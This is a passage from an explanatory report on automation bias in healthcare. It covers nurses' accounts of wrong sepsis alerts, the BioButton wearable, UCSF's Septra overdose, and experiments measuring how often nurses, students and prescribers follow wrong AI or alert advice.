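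In response to the flag, the charge nurse told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous (IV) fluids, as the hospital's protocol for suspected sepsis required. When he examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working adequately.

In sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak, which lowers blood pressure. A large volume of fluid helps refill the vessels, and healthy kidneys later pass the surplus as urine. A patient whose kidneys have failed relies on dialysis to remove it, usually three times a week. If a couple of liters run into her veins quickly, pressure can build up in the vessels of her lungs and force water into the air sacs, making it hard for her to take in oxygen. The usual remedy is more dialysis, but removing fluid tends to lower blood pressure, and this patient's blood pressure was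 already dangerously low.

Fluid can be appropriate for some dialysis patients with sepsis. Low blood pressure can kill too, and physicians disagree about how much fluid these patients should get. A protocol that prescribes one large volume for everyone leaves no room for clinicians to judge how much each patient needs.

Hart took his concern to the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. He refused. Since he was objecting to the charge nurse's own instruction, the next person up the chain of command was a physician. By luck, one overheard the argument and stepped in while Hart was still refusing to give the fluids. According to Scientific American, the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

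An earlier version of the story describes the treatment differently. In Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), which carries an Associated Press report, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of IV fluids. Both versions could describe the same treatment, since dopamine is infused slowly from a bag of fluid. But if the bag held only fluid, the physician accepted part of the protocol and objected only to the speed or the amount.

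It is unclear from either version whether the woman had sepsis. Very low blood pressure in an elderly patient is a good reason to suspect it, so the alert may have been right even if the fluids were wrong. In that case, a more accurate model would not have helped her. The protocol needed an exception for kidney failure, or a rule that a physician must see such patients before the fluids start. If it already had either, the charge nurse needed to know about it.

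A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case and that it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. In Hart's account, however, the charge nurse treated the alert as a reason to set aside what Hart had found by examining the patient. Schellmann writes that nobody acted in bad faith. The charge nurse had a very sick patient, a protocol that emphasized speed and a colleague who was refusing to start.

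### A sepsis alert for a leukemia patient at UC Davis

An alert indicated that one of oncology nurse Melissa Beebe's patients at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento had sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukemia into account. She described the case to *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2023, and *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises it.

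Her explanation is plausible. An abnormal white blood cell count is one of the standard warning signs of sepsis, and leukemia is a cancer of the tissue that makes those cells. Leukemia and its chemotherapy can both push the count far outside the normal range even when the patient has no infection. But Beebe couldn't see which readings had set off the alert, so she couldn't confirm that this was the cause. "I can't know why," she told the *Journal*. "I just have to do it."

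As Beebe understood the rules, nurses had to follow the hospital's protocol whenever the system flagged a patient for sepsis, even if no charge nurse or physician told them to. A nurse needed a physician's approval to override it, and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. Beebe followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood, although she knew that this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative.

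UC Davis described its rules differently to the *Journal*, saying that its algorithms are a starting point and that steps such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert are recommended but not required. It said nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care," and that a nurse who feels strongly that a step makes no sense for her patient should use her judgement and contact the physician.

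In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees with the alert calls a physician. Beebe understood that the blood draw goes ahead unless a physician agrees to stop it, whereas the hospital says the nurse can delay the draw while she makes the call. A busy nurse who believes Beebe's version has good reason to draw the blood, because it is quicker than finding a physician and can't get her into trouble. The hospital may have described its written policy accurately, but the policy could not help a nurse who had understood it differently.

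The blood test is easier to defend than the fluids in Nevada. Leukemia patients often have few working white cells, so an infection can kill them quickly while causing few of the usual signs. A physician might reasonably have wanted the test even after hearing Beebe's objection. The negative result doesn't prove that the alert was unreasonable when it appeared. There is no single test for sepsis, and blood cultures, the usual test for bacteria in the blood, miss some infections. Her case is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm was at fault, but better evidence that a rule about overrides, or a nurse's belief about one, can lead her to carry out a step she thinks is wrong.

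Beebe said the alerts also missed patients who were in danger. "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off," she said in *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), published by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. A nurse who relied on the alert would have made an omission error with those patients. Hospital studies are needed to measure how often sepsis alerts are wrong in either direction, since one nurse remembers some alerts better than others.

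E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, said in the same magazine that to dismiss an alert, he has to call the attending physician, and both of them have to write a report. He said he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts and would rather spend that time on the sickest patients. He finds those patients by going around and asking other nurses whether they are worried about anyone. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that its monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

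### Beebe's account of the BioButton

In 2023, UC Davis Health also began using a wearable monitor called the BioButton for patients on its bone marrow transplant and cancer services. The manufacturer, BioIntelliSense, announced the program jointly with the hospital and called it "transformational." The device sticks to the patient's chest and records resting heart rate, resting breathing rate and skin temperature up to once a minute. Software checks the readings for changes that could mean the patient is getting worse and notifies the staff.

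Beebe told Scientific American that the notifications flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. A nurse can recalculate a dose that looks wrong, but she can check an alert like this only by examining the patient again, and Beebe was already watching the patients who worried her. In IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a longer version of the Associated Press report, she said false alarms were so common that it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate.

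Beebe had raised her doubts before the device reached her unit. She is a union representative for the California Nurses Association, whose contract allows it to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders about new technology. The nurses wanted to know how well the device worked on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts. Beebe says the leaders had few clear answers and that she felt they saw the nurses as resistant to technology.

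According to Beebe, the leaders told the nurses that the device could help detect hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) early. Patients on her unit are at particular risk because many have too few platelets, the cells that help blood clot. She objected that heart rate, breathing and temperature change late in this kind of stroke. The device doesn't measure the earlier signs, which include slurred speech, poor balance and being hard to wake. A hospital can check for this problem before buying a device by listing the early signs of the condition and comparing them with what the sensor records.

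UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe said this was because nurses were noticing problems in really sick patients much faster than the device was. The hospital said it had tried the device alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. The two explanations are compatible, though the hospital's is more cautious.

Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, reported a much better experience with the same device. *Forget the nurse call button. Patients now stay connected by wearing one* (Galewitz, 2024) describes a control center where about 15 nurses and technicians monitored hundreds of patients. One morning, one technician was responsible for 446 patients. When an alert appeared, she checked the patient's record for an obvious explanation and contacted the floor nurses only if she found none. Hospital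 officials said the device had improved care and reduced the workload of bedside nurses, who could take routine vital signs every eight hours instead of every four. A nurse manager said the staff had been nervous at first but now loved it.

Staff at Houston Methodist filtered the alerts before they reached the bedside, which could explain much of the difference. The choice of speakers could also explain much of it, since mainly managers praised the system at Houston, while a union representative criticized the one at UC Davis. Neither hospital's account includes figures on whether patients did better. Houston Methodist's arrangement also carries a risk, because a nurse who takes vital signs half as often has fewer chances to notice something the sensor misses.

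### The 38½ tablets at UCSF

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disorder came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and made the case central to his 2015 book, *The Digital Doctor*. He also discussed it in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

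The error began when a pharmacist asked the resident who had ordered the drug to change her entry to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. Salber (2015) explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* that the ordering screen kept whichever unit the last entry had used, in this case milligrams per kilogram. The resident typed 160, meaning the whole dose, but the software recorded 160 milligrams for every kilogram of the boy's weight.

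The drug was ordered at 160 milligrams per kilogram and each tablet contained 160 milligrams, so the number of tablets equaled the patient's weight in kilograms. An order for 38½ tablets therefore implies a weight of about 38.5 kilograms (85 pounds) and a total dose of 6,160 milligrams. As in the heparin example, the software calculated correctly from a wrong entry.

A resident dismissed an alert about a 39-fold overdose, and a pharmacist then dismissed another. Wachter says that the pharmacist was sharing a room the size of a camper van with three others, and that alerts came up on nearly every drug. According to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), a report of a talk by Wachter, the system didn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so the overdose warning was easy to mistake for the many that didn't matter.

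The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which packed the tablets. In earlier years, a pharmacy technician would have poured them from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Nobody had designed the technician's job as a check on the dose, so that check was easy to lose when the robot took over.

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. The dose seemed large to her. According to GBH (2016), the public broadcaster in Boston, she considered asking the head nurse but didn't because the head nurse was busy. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. She asked him about the tablets, but he didn't know either, and his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

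In the end, the nurse relied on the barcode. She knew that the order had already gone through a doctor and a pharmacist, and she believed that scanning the tablets would confirm whether it was right. When she scanned the first tablet, the scanner showed that she needed 38 more. But the scan only compared the tablets with the order. Wachter says he hadn't appreciated this limit until he analyzed the case. The nurse gave the boy all the tablets, which filled half a cup.

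The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that staff discovered the error only when the patient became anxious and mildly confused and complained that he felt numb all over. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care.

None of this software was AI. The ordering system multiplied two numbers, the alerts followed fixed rules, and the robot and scanner worked from the order they received. The case is still relevant to AI-generated orders because each person's approval made the next person less likely to object. The nurse trusted the order partly because a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it, but both had dismissed warnings about it. The robot and scanner also seemed to confirm the order, although neither compared the dose with what a boy of his size should take. The five or six chances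 Wachter counts to catch the mistake were therefore far from independent.

If the nurse had phoned the resident and mentioned the number of tablets, she would very probably have interrupted the sequence of events. A vaguer question might not have revealed what she was about to give, as in *Norton*.

The number of tablets also made this error unusually easy to notice. Most wrong doses come in a single syringe or bag that looks much like the right one. If staff can convince themselves to give half a cup of tablets, a dose that is only double the right one will be harder to stop. An AI system that suggests a plausible dose for the wrong patient might give a nurse even less reason to hesitate.

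UCSF fired no one and decided to discuss the case openly because other hospitals were seeing similar errors with their new systems. Seegert reports that the hospital changed both its record system and its internal procedures. KevinMD (2015), a physicians' blog, lists among the causes a hospital culture that may have discouraged people from questioning authority or the computer. Wachter wants any health professional to be able to halt a process without fear of punishment when something seems wrong. He still says that computers have "unambiguously" made care safer overall.

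### What case reports can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) covers Hart's case and cites one report, the Scientific American article. Since the article doesn't date the event, the editors used its publication date, February 17, 2026. The Associated Press had told the same story in March 2025, so anyone who uses the database to count incidents by year will put this one in the wrong year. The entry also leaves out the Associated Press's different account of the treatment.

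The database lists patients among those harmed, although in Hart's account the physician stepped in before the woman received the large dose of fluids. The alert's developer is unknown, so the case cannot be linked with others involving the same product. An automatic classifier filed the cause under a lack of capability or robustness in the AI system, which may be wrong if the woman did have sepsis and the fault lay in the protocol. The editors write "reportedly" and "purportedly", but a reader who sees only a total will miss those words.

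Such stories cannot show how often nurses stop wrong recommendations, however many are collected. Hart may have been one of many nurses who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient that year, or one of very few. To measure the rate, researchers would need to know how many alerts appeared, how many were wrong and what the nurses did about each one.

The cases that reach the public are also an unrepresentative sample. If another nurse had given the fluids and the patient had become breathless an hour later, colleagues might well have blamed the infection or the patient's failing kidneys, and the nurse would have had no story to tell a reporter. UCSF learned of its overdose because the boy had a seizure. A double dose might have caused no symptoms, and no one would have looked for an error. Nurses also have little reason to publicise overriding an alert that turns out to be right, so the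 published cases probably make nurses look more reliable, compared with the software, than they are.

The people who report these incidents often have a stake in them. National Nurses United campaigns for nurses' right to disregard automated advice without facing discipline, and some lawmakers have since included that right in bills. Hospitals want to defend their tools and avoid lawsuits. The UCSF account is stronger than the other two because a senior physician at the hospital published an embarrassing error after speaking to everyone involved. Hart's and Beebe's accounts each come mainly from one nurse, and what happened at the bedside remains unclear even after their hospitals' replies.

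There is also very little on the newer kinds of AI-generated orders. Both sepsis cases began with an alert that led to a standing protocol, and neither involved a drug or dose drafted by a language model. Wells and Park's report describes a nurse who corrects AI-generated orders, but she is a composite, so there is no actual order, patient or outcome to examine.

Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors. Such systematic reporting can collect near misses from nurses who would never speak to a journalist, and several reports about one product may reveal a fault that each hospital had taken for an isolated error. It still depends on staff recognising that AI contributed to an error, which a signed order rarely shows.

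## Experiments with nurses given wrong AI advice

Hart and Beebe each faced a single alert, and no one knows what they would have done without it. In an experiment, researchers choose which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it. If they also collect judgements on similar cases without AI, they can measure how much the advice changed people's judgements. Three recent experiments have tested nurses or nursing students, and in all three the participants followed a good deal of wrong advice. But they were judging charts, photographs or short written cases, and none of them had an order to carry out.

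### Ten intensive-care cases at Ohio State

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses for the largest of the three experiments, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and they took part through a course activity.

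Participants took the role of a nurse monitoring patients remotely. Each of them assessed ten past intensive-care cases, some of which had turned into emergencies. The screen always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI help varied:

- none;
- a prediction, which was a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon;
- annotations, which highlighted the data that the AI treated as relevant to the patient's condition;
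- the prediction and the annotations together.

Participants then rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. The researchers had deliberately included cases where the AI did well, was mediocre or was badly wrong.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers report that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

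### What "120% worse" means

Performance can be more than 100% worse because the percentages describe how well participants told emergency patients from the others, not how many answers they got wrong. Participants did well if they rated their concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the rest, so the gap between the two ratings is a simple way to picture the score. The ratings in this table are invented, and the study's analysis also took account of participants' clinical experience.

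| | Concern for emergency patients | Concern for other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% better | 7.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 100% worse | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 120% worse | 5.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 |

At 100% worse, the ratings are the same for both groups. At 120% worse, participants are slightly more worried about patients who are fine than about patients who are about to collapse. A complete reversal, a gap of −3, would be 200% worse.

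The percentages are relative to the unaided gap, so they can make a small shift look large. If participants without AI had rated the two groups only one point apart, a 120% loss would be a shift of 1.2 points on the scale. With the three-point gap in the table, it is 3.6 points. In both cases, the ratings are no longer useful for deciding whom to see first.

The published ranges also describe the AI at its best and at its most misleading, not on a typical shift. If a tool produced a 60% gain in nine cases out of ten and a 108% loss in the tenth, the average would still be about 43% better than with no AI. A hospital that looked only at that average would buy the tool. The researchers object to averages because a frequent small benefit can hide a rare failure that kills someone. Their study doesn't show how often a real tool fails, because they picked the cases to cover the whole range.

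### Why the annotations did not protect anyone

In the Ohio State experiment, adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference to the results. Participants were misled even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The FDA's guidance, however, rests partly on the common hope that clinicians can catch software's mistakes if it shows its reasons.

The display partly explains the prediction's influence. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that participants could take in at a glance, whereas they had to read and interpret the annotations. Rayo told Ohio State University that the effect of the annotations was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator." A less prominent number, or one that appeared only after nurses had recorded their own ratings, might have misled them less, but the team did not report testing either.

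Annotations without a prediction also improved nurses' performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, though less strongly. This effect is harder to attribute to a red bar. An annotation is AI advice about what to look at, and it can also be wrong. A nurse who focuses on the highlighted readings may miss a slow rise in heart rate that was not highlighted.

Other kinds of explanation may still help. Dana caught the heparin error because the order showed the weight it was based on, which she could check against the patient. The annotations at Ohio State pointed to data already on the screen and gave participants nothing new to check them against.

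### How easy cases became hard

Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom unaided participants judged easily. AI Frontiers reports that when participants saw a misleading prediction on one of these routine cases, they consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies, or the reverse.

Wrong advice can do the most harm on cases like these, which nearly all nurses would have got right without it. When nurses can barely tell whether a patient is in danger, a bad prediction can't make their judgment much worse. A hospital that tests its nurses and its software separately would see that both score well and have different weaknesses, and might reasonably conclude that each would make up for the other's weaknesses.

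Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants had not been lazy or consciously handed the decision to the software. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the harm itself, because a concern rating does not show how a participant reached it. A participant who reasoned her way to the wrong answer could give the same rating as one who chose a number midway between her own view and the red bar.

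Whichever account is right, the finding shows a limit of the procedure nurses learn for questioning an order. Every version of the procedure begins when the nurse has a doubt, so it doesn't help a nurse who finds a wrong prediction reasonable.

### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State team calls its method joint activity testing. The researchers measure how people and AI perform together on cases ranging from those the AI handles well to those it gets badly wrong, and they report results separately for each level of AI performance. Morey and colleagues propose these as minimum requirements for evaluating AI wherever a failure could be fatal. The team has worked this way since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants, so the nursing study was unusually large by its standards.

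The researchers add that fixing each fault as it turns up is not enough, because no test before deployment will find them all and a fix can introduce new ones. They would rather designers helped staff notice and recover from failures nobody predicted. The first of their preliminary design principles, a demanding one, is that a machine should convey how it is mismatched to the world even when it has no information about the mismatch.

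A hospital could use the method on a small scale before buying a sepsis alert. It could select a dozen old charts, including several on which the alert had been wrong, and have one group of its nurses assess them with the alert and another without it. The researchers acknowledge that a full test is slow, expensive and needs expertise, and they are writing software and a guide for simpler versions. They have an interest in the method's success, but it is hard to dispute that a hospital needs to know how its nurses will respond when the tool is wrong, which a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't measure.

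### Wound photographs in Germany

Another group found the same two-way effect in a much simpler task, with physicians as well as nurses. The main publication is *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026). A first report, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), describes an experiment of the same design that ran from November 2023 to January 2024. The AI was a small image classifier, not a language model.

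Participants looked at photographs of chronic wounds and decided whether the skin at the edge was macerated, meaning swollen and soft from long contact with fluid. They judged six photographs alone, then six with an AI recommendation on the screen. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers told participants that they would see recommendations but not that any might be wrong. Specialists at two university hospitals had assessed all the photographs beforehand. The researchers did not deliberately add time pressure or competing work, so any bias came from the advice and the person.

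In the 2026 analysis, 223 physicians and nurses made 1,338 decisions with AI. Their odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the advice was correct as when it was wrong. This is a less than tenfold increase in how often they were right. For example, if participants were right 60% of the time with wrong advice, their odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Ten times that is 15, which means being right about 94% of the time.

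The participants' own characteristics mattered much less:

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Correct advice, compared with wrong advice | 10.0 |
| High accuracy before seeing any AI advice | 2.44 |
| Longer work experience | 1.89 |
| Female | 1.55 |
| Formal qualification in the field | 1.40 |

Profession, age, trust in AI and type of workplace had no significant effect. Overall, the AI did not clearly help or hurt compared with the first round, which would make sense if half the advice was wrong and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

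The first report measures how often 133 nurses and 77 physicians agreed with wrong advice, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. Nurses agreed 39% of the time and physicians 38%. Agreement was 29% among people with certified wound care training and 46% among those without it. After the researchers adjusted for training, skill and other characteristics, physicians' agreement was about nine percentage points lower than nurses', a significant difference. The adjustment probably widened the gap because a larger share of the nurses had the wound training, which had lowered their average.

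One analysis found that physicians resisted wrong advice better than nurses did, but the later one found no difference. This is weak evidence that nurses are more gullible. Training in the specific task predicts resistance more consistently than profession does, and hospitals can provide it.

Automation bias explains only part of that 39%, because some participants would have misjudged the photographs without any help. In a separate test without AI, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), 481 clinicians judged 30 wound photographs and got 79% right on average. If the photographs in the two studies were about equally hard, people would have been wrong about 21% of the time anyway, and the advice accounts for the other 18 points or so. The comparison is loose, because the two studies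 used different people and photographs, and the second used only photographs on which five experts had all agreed.

In the same test, participants with more years of experience made better decisions with AI, but experience made no difference to accuracy without AI once the researchers accounted for qualification and self-confidence. Experience may help people resist advice more than it helps them read a wound, or the two samples may have differed. The Ohio State team, drawing on its own and other studies, says that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake.

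The classifier was right on 90% of those 30 photographs, so the experiment's advice, which was wrong half the time, was far worse than clinicians would get in practice. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a wrong recommendation, not how many wrong decisions the real tool would cause.

### Wrong diagnoses and recommendations from a language model

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given nurses a wrong AI-generated drug order. Researchers have tested prescribers and pharmacists with faulty drug advice, but a nurse sees the order later and under a colleague's name. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses report the closest experiment with nurses in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (October 2026).

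Fifty-nine registered nurses and nine physicians joined the study through a paid online panel. Participants read 21 short descriptions of fictional adult patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that ChatGPT had drafted. Ten recommendations were correct and eleven were deliberately wrong, as a physician had confirmed. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been correct, and gained or lost ten points.

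Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones, though that count includes some cases where they ran out of time to answer. Excluding all unanswered cases, they rejected 13% of the correct recommendations and accepted 52% of the wrong ones.

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. They gave those ratings before learning the answer, so on average they seemed to sense something wrong, yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues caution that this group-level pattern does not show that any individual recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The experiment also forced participants to choose without asking anyone, whereas the Texas rule would require a nurse with a slight doubt to ask. Nurses may therefore have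 accepted some recommendations that they would have called someone about in practice.

Feedback did not make participants noticeably more careful. The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, even though they had by then seen the AI make mistakes. Later cases may have been harder to judge, which could explain the rise, but the share should have dropped if seeing a few errors were enough to make people check properly. Nurses on a ward get much less feedback than this, and usually none on the same day.

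One group of participants had 45 seconds for each case and the other had no time limit. They accepted 51% and 49% of the wrong recommendations, respectively. The groups also saw different cases, so the result doesn't show whether time pressure matters.

This was a small pilot, and the team could analyse only 68 of the 113 participants. Nobody checked that the participants were licensed. The experiment had no round without AI, so it cannot show how many of the errors the advice caused. Diagnosing a patient from a paragraph is also outside a hospital nurse's usual work. Nurses might do better with a drug they give every day, or worse with an order that a physician has already signed.

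### What participants could not do

Hart found the dialysis catheter by examining his patient, and Dana had a bed scale. Participants in these experiments had only what the researchers put on the screen, so they couldn't gather evidence the software lacked. They also couldn't recheck the patient twenty minutes later or ask a colleague whether the number looked right. The experiments may therefore make nurses look easier to mislead than they are at work.

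Other differences made it easier for participants to reject wrong advice than it would be on a ward. They handled one case at a time without interruption, no charge nurse pressed them to proceed, and they risked nothing by disagreeing with the AI. The UCSF nurse could have asked the head nurse about the 38½ tablets, but she still gave them. We can't reliably tell from the experiments which set of differences has the larger effect.

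Nearly everyone in the Ohio State sample was a student. Students have seen fewer deteriorating patients and may rely more on a prediction, but they may also be more used to being tested and more alert to a trick. The twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether experienced staff would have done better. A concern rating is also only an indirect measure of what a nurse would do. A nurse who rates a patient 4 instead of 7 might still check on him on her next round.

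These limits leave more doubt about how much harm wrong advice would do on a ward than about whether it can mislead nurses. Two teams in different countries, using different tasks and kinds of software, found that people did better with correct advice and worse with wrong advice, and the online pilot's results were in the same direction.

### How accurate the AI would have to be

If nurses follow much of the wrong advice they receive, one remedy is to give them less of it. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, published in the journal JMIR Nursing, tries to calculate how accurate an AI must be to keep errors below a chosen level. The model has two steps. The first estimates reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the AI:

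Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201*A* − 0.20*E* + 0.20*C* + 0.10*AE* + 0.10*AC*

Here *A* is the AI's accuracy from 0 to 1, *E* is the nurse's years of experience divided by ten, and *C* is the complexity of the task, from 0 for low to 1 for high. The second step assumes that an error happens when the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it:

Error = reliance × (1 − *A*)

For a new nurse with a complex task and an AI that is right 70% of the time, reliance on the AI is 0.471 + 0.141 + 0.20 + 0.07, or about 0.88. Multiplying this by the AI's 0.30 chance of being wrong gives an error rate of about 26%. The AI would have to be right about 89% of the time to bring the error rate below 10%. For a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task, 81% would be enough.

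This threshold is not the point at which using the AI beats working without it. The basic model can't identify that point because it assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. Tajima also gives a version that drops the assumption. If *R* is reliance and *p* is the nurse's own accuracy, then:

Team error = *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*)

Without the AI, the nurse's error rate is 1 − *p*. If she follows good and bad advice equally often, the AI lowers that rate only when it is more accurate than she is (*A* > *p*), whatever the value of *R*. For example, if the new nurse would get 80% of these decisions right alone, the AI that is right 70% of the time raises her error rate from 20% to about 29%, while one that is right 90% of the time lowers it to about 11%.

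The numbers in the reliance formula do not come from nurses. Tajima estimated the first two from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers used an algorithm to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. The values for experience and complexity are assumptions informed by earlier research, including the wound study. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and puts more weight on their order, in which new nurses doing complex tasks need the most accurate AI. The paper also puts the accuracy of general-purpose language models on complex clinical tasks at 50% to 70%, but that range comes from studies published in 2024, and newer models are much stronger. The formula works with any accuracy figure measured on the task in question.

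In the speed-dating data, people's reliance on the AI rose by only about two percentage points for every ten-point gain in its accuracy. If nurses behave similarly, they will follow a poor tool nearly as often as a good one, and a hospital can't count on them to abandon the poor one.

Better AI can't remove every error. In the model, an experienced nurse with a simple task often relies on her own judgment instead of the AI's advice. If she is right 80% of those times, the team will be wrong in almost 9% of cases even with a perfect AI.

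In the model, the AI can be less accurate if nurses catch some of its mistakes. For a new nurse with a complex task, the AI must be right 78% of the time to keep errors below 20%. If she caught half of the wrong recommendations that she would otherwise have followed, an AI that was right 52% of the time would be enough. Tajima chose "half" for illustration, but the online pilot suggests it isn't unrealistic. Participants in the pilot accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so they followed wrong advice about 0.6 times as often as correct advice. However, they earned points just for rejecting wrong advice and never had to work out what the patient needed instead.

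## Experiments with prescribers and pharmacists, who check orders first

A wrong AI-generated order usually reaches a nurse only after a prescriber has signed it and, if it is for a drug, a pharmacist has approved it. The number of wrong orders that reach nurses therefore depends on how often prescribers and pharmacists miss mistakes. Most experiments on this have tested prescribers, and most have asked for diagnoses rather than orders. Several also tested ways to reduce missed mistakes.

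### Wrong and missing alerts in electronic prescribing

The experiment closest to everyday prescribing used simple alerts, not AI. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case listed three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of them dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

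In three of the cases the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three it correctly warned them about the dangerous drug. In the remaining three it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one.

| | Prescribed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

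Students working without alerts missed about half the errors, so correct alerts helped a great deal. But when the system failed to warn students about an error, they did much worse than with no system. The experiment always paired a missing warning with a false one, which may have contributed to this. A student who had just removed the flagged drug could easily have felt she had found the problem and stopped looking. Because of the pairing, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two failures.

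As a rough estimate from these figures, students would prescribe fewer dangerous drugs with the system than without it if it were right in more than about 41% of cases. The system would have to be right in about 96% of cases for them to leave out no more safe drugs than they did unaided. Both estimates assume that students would respond in the same way however accurate the system was, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became worse at noticing failures as the automation became more reliable.

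A missing AI prompt can have the same effect on specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the group was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. An order that reaches a nurse without an alert may therefore have had less scrutiny than one with an alert.

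### How much people checked

The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always consult the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert. If the alert and the reference disagreed, the students were to follow the reference. Some did, and students who overrode a false warning often wrote that the reference did not list the problem.

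In other research on automation that Lyell and colleagues cite, people who looked up less of the relevant information followed more of the wrong advice, which supports the view that checking prevents errors. But some people in those experiments opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing."

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its advice is difficult to verify. A prescriber can look up a drug interaction in a moment, but to verify a recommendation based on three years of a patient's notes, she may have to read the notes, which she probably used the software to avoid.

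Surprisingly, neither interruptions nor longer drug lists changed how often the students followed wrong alerts. The half-finished order stayed on the screen during an interruption, so it was easy to resume. A physician who gets a phone call while signing orders for three patients has a harder task.

### Flawed advice from a language model

A language model can give a physician a full argument for a diagnosis instead of a one-line alert. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested what happens when that argument is wrong. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers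 critically.

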